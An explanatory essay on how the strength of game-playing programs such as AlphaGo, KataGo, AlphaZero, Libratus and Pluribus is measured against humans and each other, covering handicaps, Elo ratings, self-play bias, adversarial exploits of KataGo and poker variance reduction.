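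The Ke Jie match had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it was slow and serious but only three games long. The two records are much more convincing together than either alone. The online score implies that the program was at least 480 Elo points above its average opponent in fast games. Anyone arguing that the best humans were still its equals in slow games would have to claim that extra time was worth hundreds of points more to a human than to the program, and that Ke was unlucky three times in a row.

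### Winning by half a point

Ke lost his first game to AlphaGo by half a point, the smallest possible margin in modern Go. This does not show that AlphaGo nearly lost, because it chose its moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a line of play with a 99 percent chance of winning by 1.5 points over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20. Once ahead, it would give up points to make the win safer, which may be why its 167th move against Lee looked like a mistake.

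The games decided by counting points support this explanation. Master played 15, 14 online and one against Ke. The typical margin in the online games was 2.5 points, and the largest was 7.5. If the games had been as close as these scores suggest, Master should have lost about half of them. It won all 15, which would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of happening if each game were even.

The winning margin is more informative when a program plays for points. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained a program to aim for a high score in Go on a small 9×9 board. They report that it became superhuman at that size and could also play with handicaps while making fewer needlessly weak moves. So AlphaGo gave away points because of the goal DeepMind had set, and a strong program doesn't have to play that way. KataGo, a free program by the American computer scientist David Wu, also takes the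 expected score into account when choosing moves.

### Stones as a measure

Further games on even terms would have revealed little about the size of Master's lead. Another 540 wins in a row would only have raised the minimum gap from 480 Elo points to about 880. A handicap, which gives the weaker side an advantage, makes the gap measurable. The organisers can increase the handicap until the weaker side wins about half the games, and the handicap at that point shows how far apart the players are.

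In an even game of Go, White receives about 7.5 points, called komi, for moving second. In a two-stone game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White receives only half a point. In an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse describes this as a head start of about one and a half moves and values it at 18 or 18.5 points.

As Go programs improved, handicaps went to the human player instead of the program. Before AlphaGo, the programs Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten 9-dan professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. In December 2019, Lee Sedol lost a three-game match 2–1 to HanDol, a Korean program, despite having a handicap in part of the match. In the mailing-list discussion *Human vs AI handicap go*, Smith (2019) noted that White apparently received komi in the game Lee won, which would have reduced the advantage from his handicap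 stones.

A handicap can also be given in points. A player who starts with an empty board and 18 extra points has roughly the same lead as one with two stones, but the two advantages require different skills. One contributor to the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?* argues that extra stones test how well Black can attack, because a stone on the side of the board is worth little to a player who doesn't use it to attack. The thread treats stones, points and winning percentages as separate, legitimate measures of a gap in strength.

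The result also depends on how well the stronger side plays when giving a handicap. Another argument in the same thread is that a perfect player might be surprisingly bad at this. Facing five extra stones, it would see that it must lose against perfect replies and would settle for a small loss. By the time a human opponent made mistakes, it would already have given up the chance to build a large territory.

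Wu thinks that strong humans do better than KataGo when they give a much weaker player more than six stones, even though KataGo beats those same humans in ordinary games. KataGo has no model of which positions weaker humans find hard. To give it some practice at playing with an advantage, Wu let one side in some training games examine up to eight times as many continuations as the other, and both sides had this information as input. The side with more computing learned to steer towards positions where the other would make mistakes. A program trained this way has a handicap mode, so its skill at giving two stones depends on its settings.

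### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, then 26 and the top-ranked player in the world, played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since the Lee Sedol match. He had said beforehand that nobody could currently beat AI in an even game. According to the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he received 50 million won (about $36,000) for each game and another 50 million for each win, and he would get a luxury car if he won twice.

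The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to make every move within 20 seconds, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). It therefore had at most about 48 minutes of thinking time in the longest game. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020.

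| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

KataGo opened the first game by approaching one of Shin's corners in a way that Hong Min-pyo, the coach of South Korea's national team, said he had never seen. Shin kept his lead until the middle of the game. According to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*, he then made a mistake at move 90 and, in his next big decision at move 102, tried to surround a large group of white stones in the centre. The group escaped, and Shin resigned more than a hundred moves later.

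Under this match's unusual rules, a player could resign only after two-thirds of the time limit had passed, and only if one side had captured a large group or the gap had reached 30 points.

In the second game, Shin tried to reduce the area left to fight over. He chose a joseki, a standard opening sequence, that ran to 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board. Morse thinks KataGo played into it because the position would be very difficult for a player seeing it for the first time, but Shin had memorised it. After move 150 he cut through White's stones in the centre, although he had promised before the match to avoid fighting. He told reporters he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The game took about four hours and 50 minutes.

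The third game was quieter, with no major fight, and lasted about three hours and 20 minutes. Shin spent almost two and a half minutes on his first move in order to leave the line he had studied with KataGo. He then built a large territory along the top and into the centre.

Broadcasters of the series showed an AI estimate of each side's chance of winning, which put Shin's chance at 99 percent at the start of every game, including the one he lost. The estimate is a poor forecast for a human because it assumes that both sides will play as well as the program does. Professionals who start with the same two stones against FineArt, a strong Chinese program, lose about 90 percent of their games, according to Morse.

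The points are a little more informative. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead, and he lost about 14 points of that lead in the second game and only 7 in the third. Seven points is slightly less than komi, the compensation White gets in an even game. Morse mentions, but doesn't believe, the inference that Shin could have kept the game close as Black with no extra stones if White had received no komi. Shin could afford to give up points in return for simpler positions because he was far ahead. In an even game he would have no lead to protect, and he told Kyunghyang Shinmun (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*) that he would have to return to his usual aggressive style.

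Anyone can download KataGo, so spectators of this match ran it at home and compared its choices with the moves on the board, which Kasparov could not do with Deep Blue in 1997. Morse found the strange opening move in the first game extremely unlikely for KataGo with its handicap mode off, although its choices do include a small random element. Other viewers got different moves in the second game when they gave the program more time. These findings do not show that anything was wrong, but to reproduce the moves exactly, viewers would also have needed the settings and logs.

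### Why the result surprised people

Before the match, many Go experts said one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts thought a human might need six stones, the Korea Times reports. Shin had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with two stones, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and had won a fair number of games even when it gave them three or four.

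If Shin had the same 10 percent chance per game that professionals have against FineArt, he would win at least two games out of three 3 percent of the time. So either he was very lucky or his chances were better than 10 percent.

The FineArt games are casual, with about one minute per move, whereas Shin had five hours, months of preparation and a large prize to play for. He is also much stronger than the average professional. However, the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's handicap features, and Morse thinks a KataGo with those features on would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin and might have won it. Go Magic's course on the games, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), describes the stones and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances, and by that standard 2–1 is an ordinary result.

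Wu estimates that KataGo is about two stones stronger than the very best professionals in games at tournament speed, and says he could believe three or four stones for weaker professionals or extremely fast games. FineArt's record is consistent with this. It won 90 percent of its games while giving two stones, which implies a lead of about 380 Elo points on top of the handicap. A stone may be worth roughly 400 Elo points among professionals. If so, FineArt would be about three stones stronger than its usual opponents in fast games.

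The prediction of six stones probably came from results between programs, but an advantage over another program may not carry over to people. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0, and KataGo is probably stronger still, so it is easy to imagine an enormous gap between KataGo and any human. DeepMind said Master was three stones stronger than the version that played Lee, and then had to explain that Master did not have the same advantage over top human players.

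There is also a limit to how many stones any player can give, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Professionals used to say that a top player would need about three stones against God. Morse believes KataGo is already within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If both guesses are roughly right, a six-stone handicap was never plausible. A program can keep improving its Elo rating by consistently beating its predecessors by a point or two, but those points hardly change the handicap a human needs.

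Three games are too few to determine how large that handicap is. Shin won two of them, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 99 percent for his chance of winning each game on these terms. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

The sponsors plan to hold the match every year, Morse told Lantz. If KataGo is about 400 Elo points better than Shin even after giving two stones, they would need around nine games, or three annual matches, for a good chance of showing it. But they also want to strengthen KataGo's settings from year to year, and results under different settings can't simply be added together.

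### Playing without a knight

In chess, the stronger side gives a handicap, called odds, by starting without one of its pieces. Chess handicaps increase in larger steps than Go handicaps, because only combinations such as a rook for a bishop fall between a pawn and a knight, and players can't add half a point of compensation. Losing a knight is normally decisive against a strong player.

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in a match at knight odds. He exchanged pieces whenever he could and kept the positions simple, an approach similar to Shin's in Go six years later. Komodo was far stronger than any human in ordinary chess, but like most engines it chose its moves as if its opponent would find the best replies. This method works poorly in a lost position, where the program needs its opponent to make a mistake.

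Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers later trained versions specifically for giving odds. The knight-odds version avoids exchanges and looks for positions that are difficult for a human to play, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games. Leela's success and Komodo's defeat don't show that Leela is a knight better than Komodo at ordinary chess, since the two programs were designed for different tasks. A program's record at knight odds measures both how well it plays chess and how well it can trick a strong human.

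## Programs rated against other programs and against themselves

DeepMind published no matches between AlphaGo Zero and a human. DeepMind called AlphaGo Zero superhuman because the program had beaten other programs that had beaten the best humans. The claim therefore depends on how well results against programs predict results against people.

### From Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The smaller one trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then matched it against the exact program that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same time limits as in Seoul. It won 100–0, using four of Google's specialised chips against the older program's 48. The larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, then beat Master 89–11. Master had beaten professionals 60–0 online and Ke Jie 3–0. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver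 and Hassabis (2017) called the new program "arguably the strongest Go player in history".

The 100–0 score puts the smaller version at least 570 Elo points ahead of the program that beat Lee. The 89–11 score puts the larger version between about 250 and 490 points ahead of Master. The match with Master is more useful for comparing the larger version with humans, because Master had a far better record against them than the program that beat Lee.

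If Master beats the best humans and AlphaGo Zero beats Master, then AlphaGo Zero should beat the best humans. This inference assumes transitivity, and it would fail if AlphaGo Zero had a weakness that humans could exploit but Master could not.

### Checking the ratings

Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move and calculated Elo ratings from it.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
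| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 5,185 |
| Master | 4,858 |
| The version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The program in the last row plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without looking ahead. Search therefore accounts for 2,130 points of AlphaGo Zero's rating. A program's rating applies only to the settings it played with.

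In ratings based on very fast games, AlphaGo Zero leads Master by 327 points, which predicts that it will win 87 percent of their games. It won 89 percent, close to the predicted rate, in a separate, slower match with two hours for each side.

The formula printed in the manuscript does not give this prediction. It is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp((rating of b − rating of a)/400))

which uses powers of e instead of powers of 10. Under this formula, a lead of 200 points would mean winning 62 percent of games, and a lead of 327 points only 69 percent. But the manuscript also states that a 200-point gap corresponds to a 75 percent chance of winning, which is roughly true with powers of 10. The result against Master fits powers of 10 too. So the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the ratings.

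### The test during training

AlphaGo Zero's training already included a long series of matches between programs. Each new version had to pass a 400-game trial with a threshold of 55 percent. When two versions are equally strong, the score over 400 games typically varies by 2.5 percentage points through luck (one standard error), so the threshold was two standard errors above an even score.

Training produced a new candidate every 1,000 steps, or about 700 candidates in the three-day run and 3,100 in the 40-day run. A candidate that was no better than the version it would replace still had about one chance in 50 of passing, so a few may well have passed by luck. These did little harm, because they were about as good as the versions they replaced.

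Passing the test showed only that a version could beat its immediate predecessor. In principle, a program could keep passing without improving overall, if each version beat the last but lost to an older one. Silver and colleagues therefore also compared versions from different stages of training with each other and with outside programs, and found steady progress.

### Why self-play ratings come out too high

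Silver and colleagues added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to their rating calculation. They explain that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias", but do not say how large the bias was or what caused it.

One likely cause is that a program and its predecessor play in similar ways. They often reach the same kinds of positions, so a small improvement in handling them can decide many games. Games against an opponent with a different style reach those positions less often, so the improvement wins fewer games.

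Suppose a program goes through ten improvements, and each new version beats the previous one 64 percent of the time, a gap of 100 Elo points. The last version is then rated 1,000 points above the first, which implies odds of 316 to 1 in its favor. Now suppose that each improvement adds only 50 points against humans. A human who was equal to the first version would be 500 points behind the last, which would be favored by about 18 to 1. The last version would still be much stronger than the human, but its rating would overstate the gap by 500 points.

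The added human matches corrected this only roughly, because they included only ten games, too few to measure the gap precisely. The calculation also reused older ratings for the version that beat Fan Hui and for three earlier Go programs, but these are little help in estimating the distance between Lee Sedol and a program rated above 5,000. That estimate could be wrong by hundreds of points even if the programs are ranked in the right order.

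On the Go forum Life in 19x19, Uberdude (2018), in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, put the best humans at about 3,600 on DeepMind's Elo scale, almost 1,600 points below AlphaGo Zero. John Fairbairn, another contributor, estimated that a handicap stone was worth 200 points, so a top professional would need about nine stones. He found even half of that hard to believe. Uberdude replied that turning Elo gaps into stones was "like converting apples to volts". He recalled that the program Leela Zero had easily beaten a professional in even games and at two stones, but lost easily at three. The later handicap games against KataGo also suggested a lead of only a few stones.

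### Agreement with human experts

On a set of professional games, the human-trained network that AlphaGo Zero had overtaken picked the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero and 51.3 percent for the 40-day version. Agreement with professionals is some evidence of strength, since the stronger AlphaGo Zero version agreed with them more often than the weaker one, but the weakest of the three players agreed with them most often.

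Silver and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared network designs. The older AlphaGo used one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. Combining them made the program slightly worse at predicting professional moves but raised its playing strength by around 600 Elo points.

Predicting the winner of a professional game is a different kind of test, because the game's result shows whether the prediction was right. The self-taught network did better on this test, with an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. A network that always called the game even would score 0.25. These figures come from the manuscript's table of results, but a sentence in its main text reverses the order of the two networks.

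### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. According to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the two programs played in private, and AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72.

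An equal player would win all 28 decisive games about once in 268 million attempts, so luck does not plausibly explain the result. The critics objected to the terms of the match. The Register's *Checkmate* reports objections from José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers.

Both programs had exactly one minute for each move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into helping it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and the fixed limit made that work useless. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Romstad added, in a longer statement that Pineta posted on Lichess as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, that the version was a year old and used far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested.

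Camacho Collados also complained that AlphaZero had much more computing power. He was partly referring to the 5,000 chips that generated its training games, but AlphaZero no longer had those chips during the match. A stronger objection is that the two programs played on different kinds of hardware, so nobody could say whether they had equal resources. DeepMind had also published only ten of the games, all of them AlphaZero wins, and had not released the program.

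Playing more games under the same conditions would not have answered these objections, because a larger sample reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of any conditions that put one side at a disadvantage. Stockfish's developers had not agreed to the conditions, and they could have told DeepMind in advance which ones would weaken their program.

DeepMind ran a new match in early 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the results that December in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

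| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time for each side | 1 minute a move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead | about 100 points | about 52 points |

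In the second match, Stockfish used the same kind of hardware as in the championship it had won. It also had a database of perfectly solved endgames, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). AlphaZero's lead was about half as large as in the first match. This is what we would expect if the terms of the first match had weakened Stockfish, but several conditions changed at once, and AlphaZero had also been updated. Over 1,000 games, the 95 percent interval for the new lead was about 44 to 60 points.

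Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess. This is why a program that won 155 games and lost 6 led by only 52 points. A program that can draw half its games against any opponent scores at least 25 percent, so no opponent can be more than about 190 points ahead of it. In chess, draws shrink the rating gaps between programs while self-play bias inflates them.

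DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. The newer version did almost no better. The opening book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White, but Stockfish still did not win the match. In that match, AlphaZero varied its opening moves slightly to avoid repeating the same game, and it lost some extra games as a result.

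The most informative extra test gave Stockfish its full three hours and AlphaZero only a fraction of that. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. AlphaZero's advantage was therefore equivalent to between ten and thirty times as much thinking time. Unlike the 52-point lead, this measure doesn't shrink when strong programs draw often.

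The result of the time-handicap match still depends on the machines used. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. Stockfish cannot use the chips AlphaZero was designed for, so no neutral machine suited both. The result applies only to two programs on two particular computers, and someone who thinks Stockfish should have had a faster one can still dispute the size of the lead.

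In shogi, AlphaZero beat the champion program Elmo in 91.2 percent of games. In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero in 61 percent. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), said that AlphaZero became the strongest player in history in each game. The Go match did not establish this, because the opponent was the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Uberdude pointed out that a 61 percent score against that version would give AlphaZero a rating of about 4,500, below both Master and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero.

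### Why chess engines have their own scale

The dispute was about which of two programs was stronger. Nobody doubted that Stockfish could beat any human. Several organisations publish ratings for chess engines, and the best engines are rated much higher than any person, but the difference between an engine's rating and the world champion's does not reliably measure how much stronger the engine is.

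*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about a chess engine that taught itself, put the best engines of the time above 3,200 on the rating scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, was rated 2,853. But Lai adds that humans with official ratings had played too few games against computers to compare the two groups' ratings accurately.

More games between top humans and top engines would be of limited help in comparing their ratings. Lai wrote that even the best humans had no realistic chance against a modern engine running on a phone, and if the engine wins every game, the results give only a minimum for its rating lead. Games between humans and weaker engines are therefore needed to connect the two rating pools, and games among engines are needed to measure the rest of the gap.

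The SSDF, which keeps a Swedish engine list, tried to keep its ratings in line with human ones by adjusting them by hand. It lowered every rating by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, because the top engines looked too strong compared with humans. Subtracting the same number from every rating leaves the gaps between engines unchanged, so it cannot correct gaps that are too large.

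Engine lists also disagree with each other. The forum post *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* compares how two well-known lists rate engines at about strong amateur level. One list rates most of these engines perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than the other. The post attributes the gap to the different programs the lists use to calculate ratings.

The Computer Chess Index (2026), a smaller list, tried to connect its scale to human players by running some of its engines on Lichess. It warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, but gives an approximate conversion:

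Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

An engine rated 3,000 on the index would have about 2,630 on Lichess, while one rated 1,500 would have about 1,810. A 400-point lead on the index, which gives the stronger engine an expected score of 91 percent, shrinks to about 220 points on Lichess, where the expected score is 78 percent. Because the gap changes, adding a constant is not enough to turn an engine rating into a human one. Self-play bias may not explain all of the difference, since playing conditions on Lichess differ in other ways.

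### How KataGo got a rating of 4,500

In Go, researchers have tried to connect the two scales through a chain of results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) wanted to estimate KataGo's strength on a scale for human professionals, where the top player was rated 3,845. Their chain began with ELF OpenGo, a program that had played professionals. The visits in the table are roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move.

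| Program | Evidence for its rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, early version, 80,000 visits | Won 20–0 against four top-30 professionals; assumed to be 400 points above the best human | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | 150 points stronger than the early version | 4,395 |
| Original KataGo, 80,000 visits | Slightly better than ELF OpenGo when both had 1,600 visits | 4,395 |
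| Original KataGo, 1,600 visits | About 834 points weaker with less search | 3,561 |
| Newer KataGo, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the program above | 2,738 |
| Newer KataGo, 512 visits | About 1,762 points stronger with search | 4,500 |

The final rating is about 650 points above the best human's. Only the first row involves games against people. Every other row uses games between programs and depends on transitivity.

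Self-play bias affects this estimate less than one might expect from such a long chain. The chain goes down 1,657 points from ELF OpenGo to KataGo without search, then up 1,762 points to KataGo with search. If all gaps between programs are too large, the errors nearly cancel. Halving every gap between programs would lower the final rating only to about 4,370.

Halving the gaps would have a much larger effect on KataGo without search, raising its rating from 2,738 to about 3,490, well inside the world's top 100. Wang and colleagues had separate evidence of its strength, because a slightly older version had played people on a Go server and reached a rank similar to that of a top-100 European player. That rank fits a rating near 2,738 much better than one near 3,490. They caution that people play less seriously on such servers and may cheat, but the comparison suggests that the gaps were not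 double their true size.

The final figure depends mostly on the assumption in the first row. Under the method that Wang and colleagues used, a 20–0 record supports a win rate of only 83 percent or more, a lead of about 280 points instead of 400. Two of the four professionals also ranked only 23rd and 30th in the world. A more cautious estimate for KataGo would be somewhat below 4,400, which is still far above any human. This estimate is not comparable with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, which comes from a different rating pool.

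Wang and colleagues were less successful with a copy of AlphaZero that had never played humans or KataGo. They estimated its rating through older programs whose level against humans was roughly known. Starting from the weak program GNU Go, they got 3,174, which is around the world's top 300. Starting from the stronger Pachi, they got 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much search Pachi used. The highest estimate makes AlphaZero almost equal to the best human, while the lowest makes that human a favorite by nearly 50 to 1. The copy was 1,230 to 2,099 points ahead of the older programs, and over gaps that large, a small error in the assumptions leads to a very large error in the rating.

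### A weak player that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues also trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, eight times as many as the version rated 4,500 used. By the Elo formula, this would put the new program more than 600 points above KataGo, and therefore above 5,000. But ordinary amateurs can beat the new program because it does not play Go well. It beats KataGo by leading it into serious blunders.

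KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the new program, and the new program beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies. This cycle does not directly contradict them, because it includes a very weak player, but it shows that a highly rated program can still be weak against a particular low-rated opponent.

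More thinking time helped KataGo only a little. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour a move even on powerful home computers, it still lost 36 of 50 games (72 percent). The program that beat it did much worse against opponents it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Even these wins are surprising, because the program loses to amateurs.

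People could also use the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the program's strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

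KataGo's developers responded by adding some of the troublesome positions to its training. The attacking program then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions, even though that version used only 32 visits. After more training, the attacking program won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had used it to practise and analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Thousands of games had accurately shown that KataGo was superhuman against opponents who played ordinary Go. Those games could not show how it would do against someone looking for its mistakes, and it was not superhuman against a human who knew its weakness.

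AlphaGo Zero had faced far fewer kinds of opponent when DeepMind called it superhuman, and outsiders could not download it to look for weaknesses. The evidence about AlphaZero is more direct. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, and that this opponent won 65 percent of games when the copy had 800 search visits per move.

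## Games with luck, hidden information or many opponents

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position and there are no cards or dice, so a hundred games are enough to separate two players of clearly different strength. In poker, luck in the cards affects the results so much that a hundred hands reveal almost nothing about which player is better.

Researchers have studied heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em more than any other form of poker. Two players each get two private cards, up to five shared cards appear face up, and either player can bet any amount up to all their chips. The unit for wins and losses is the big blind, the larger of two forced bets.

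In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million poker hands between two copies of the same program. The result of a single hand typically varied by about 13 big blinds, while professionals consider an average win of 0.09 big blinds per hand huge. A player whose real advantage is 0.147 big blinds per hand will still be behind nearly half the time after 100 hands, about 36 percent of the time after 1,000, and about 13 percent of the time after 10,000.

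In 2015 four professional poker players played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days and won by slightly more than 0.09 big blinds per hand. The margin of error was also about 0.09, given a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand. Burch and colleagues therefore describe the result as on the edge of statistical significance, even though each professional had played for dozens of hours.

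### Libratus

In January 2017, four specialists in two-player poker, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a big blind of $100, that is 0.147 big blinds per hand. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the program, put the probability of such a result at 0.0002 if Libratus had no real advantage. This implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.22 big blinds per hand. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

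The chips were not real money, so the organisers gave the professionals another reason to try. They set aside $200,000 and guaranteed each of the four players $20,000. They divided the other $120,000 according to how much better each player did against Libratus than the worst of the four. The professionals would collect the full $200,000 between them whether or not they beat the program, but anyone who stopped trying would lose money to his colleagues.

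The probability of 0.0002 assumes that the hands were independent and that nothing changed during the match, and neither assumption was quite true. Each night, Libratus computed responses to some of the bet sizes that its opponents had used most that day and that it had handled only approximately, so a weakness that the professionals found one day could be gone the next. The match therefore tested the program with its nightly updates, and a fixed version might have done worse.

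### Swapping the cards

The organisers reduced the luck of the deal by having every hand played twice, a method known in bridge as duplicate. Two professionals sat in separate rooms, each playing a copy of the program. If the first got a pair of aces against the program's kings, the second got the kings against the program's aces, with the same shared cards. If the first professional won 40 big blinds with the aces and the second lost 30 with the kings, each result alone would mostly reflect the cards, but together they would put the humans 10 big blinds ahead.

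Duplicate deals don't remove all the luck. The two rooms may bet differently, so the same hand may end early in one room and build a very large pot in the other. Good poker also requires bluffing at random, and a player may happen to bluff against a strong hand in one room but not in the other.

### Subtracting an estimate of luck

AIVAT, a method developed by Burch and colleagues, corrects the score after each hand using a rough estimate of how many chips each situation is worth to the program. For each card dealt, the researchers average this estimate over all the cards that could have come, subtract the estimate for the card that did come, and add the difference to the program's result. This lowers the result if the card was lucky and raises it if the card was unlucky.

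Suppose a program gets a strong hand a quarter of the time and a weak hand otherwise, and it wins 7 chips with a strong hand and loses 2 with a weak one. The researchers wrongly estimate these values at +6 and −1, which gives a weighted average of +0.75.

| | How often | Real result | Estimate | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hand | 1/4 | +7 | +6 | 0.75 − 6 = −5.25 | +1.75 |
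| Weak hand | 3/4 | −2 | −1 | 0.75 + 1 = +1.75 | −0.25 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |

The corrected results are 2 chips apart instead of 9. Their average is still exactly right even though the estimates were wrong, because the corrections average zero whatever numbers the researchers use. A poor estimate removes less of the luck but does not favour either side, as long as the researchers choose it before they see the results.

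AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices. The researchers know the program's strategy, so if it bluffs 30 percent of the time in some position, they can treat the bluff like a card dealt with a 30 percent probability. They can also average over the private cards that the program could have held while betting in the same way, because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted identically. The researchers can't correct for a human's random choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

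In simulated hands of Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10, where a big blind was 2 chips. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduces it by a factor of about ten. Measuring a win rate to within 0.05 big blinds per hand would take about 259,000 hands without AIVAT, or 25,000 with it. At the pace of the Libratus match, four professionals would need 43 days to play the hands without AIVAT and just over four days with it.

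How much luck AIVAT removes depends on its estimates. In a tiny form of poker called Leduc hold'em, it cut the spread by 99.8 percent when the program played a copy of itself, which was the situation the estimates were based on. It cut the spread by 75 percent when the opponent called or raised at random. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT worked even better in evaluating DeepStack, another poker program, than in the Texas hold'em simulations.

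DeepStack also beat professionals, but Brown and Sandholm object that those players did not specialise in the two-player game. AIVAT can give a more precise estimate of the win rate against them, but that does not show how DeepStack would do against specialists.

### Pluribus and the six-player table

The researchers behind Libratus later built Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, and tested it in 2019. In the main test, thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker, took turns playing in groups of five against one copy of the program. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and shared $50,000. Each player was guaranteed 40 cents per hand and could earn up to $1.60 by playing well. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists this test among the landmark uses of AIVAT.

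After the AIVAT correction, Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. A program with no advantage would do at least this well about 3 percent of the time, and a 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. This is much weaker evidence than the Libratus result. Without AIVAT, the same precision would have required roughly 100,000 hands.

A positive win rate also means less with six players than with two. It shows that Pluribus did better than the average player at the table, but one of the humans might have done even better. Brown and Sandholm had given a related reason for using the two-player game with Libratus, which was that opponents at a larger table can collude and one bad player can make a mediocre one look good.

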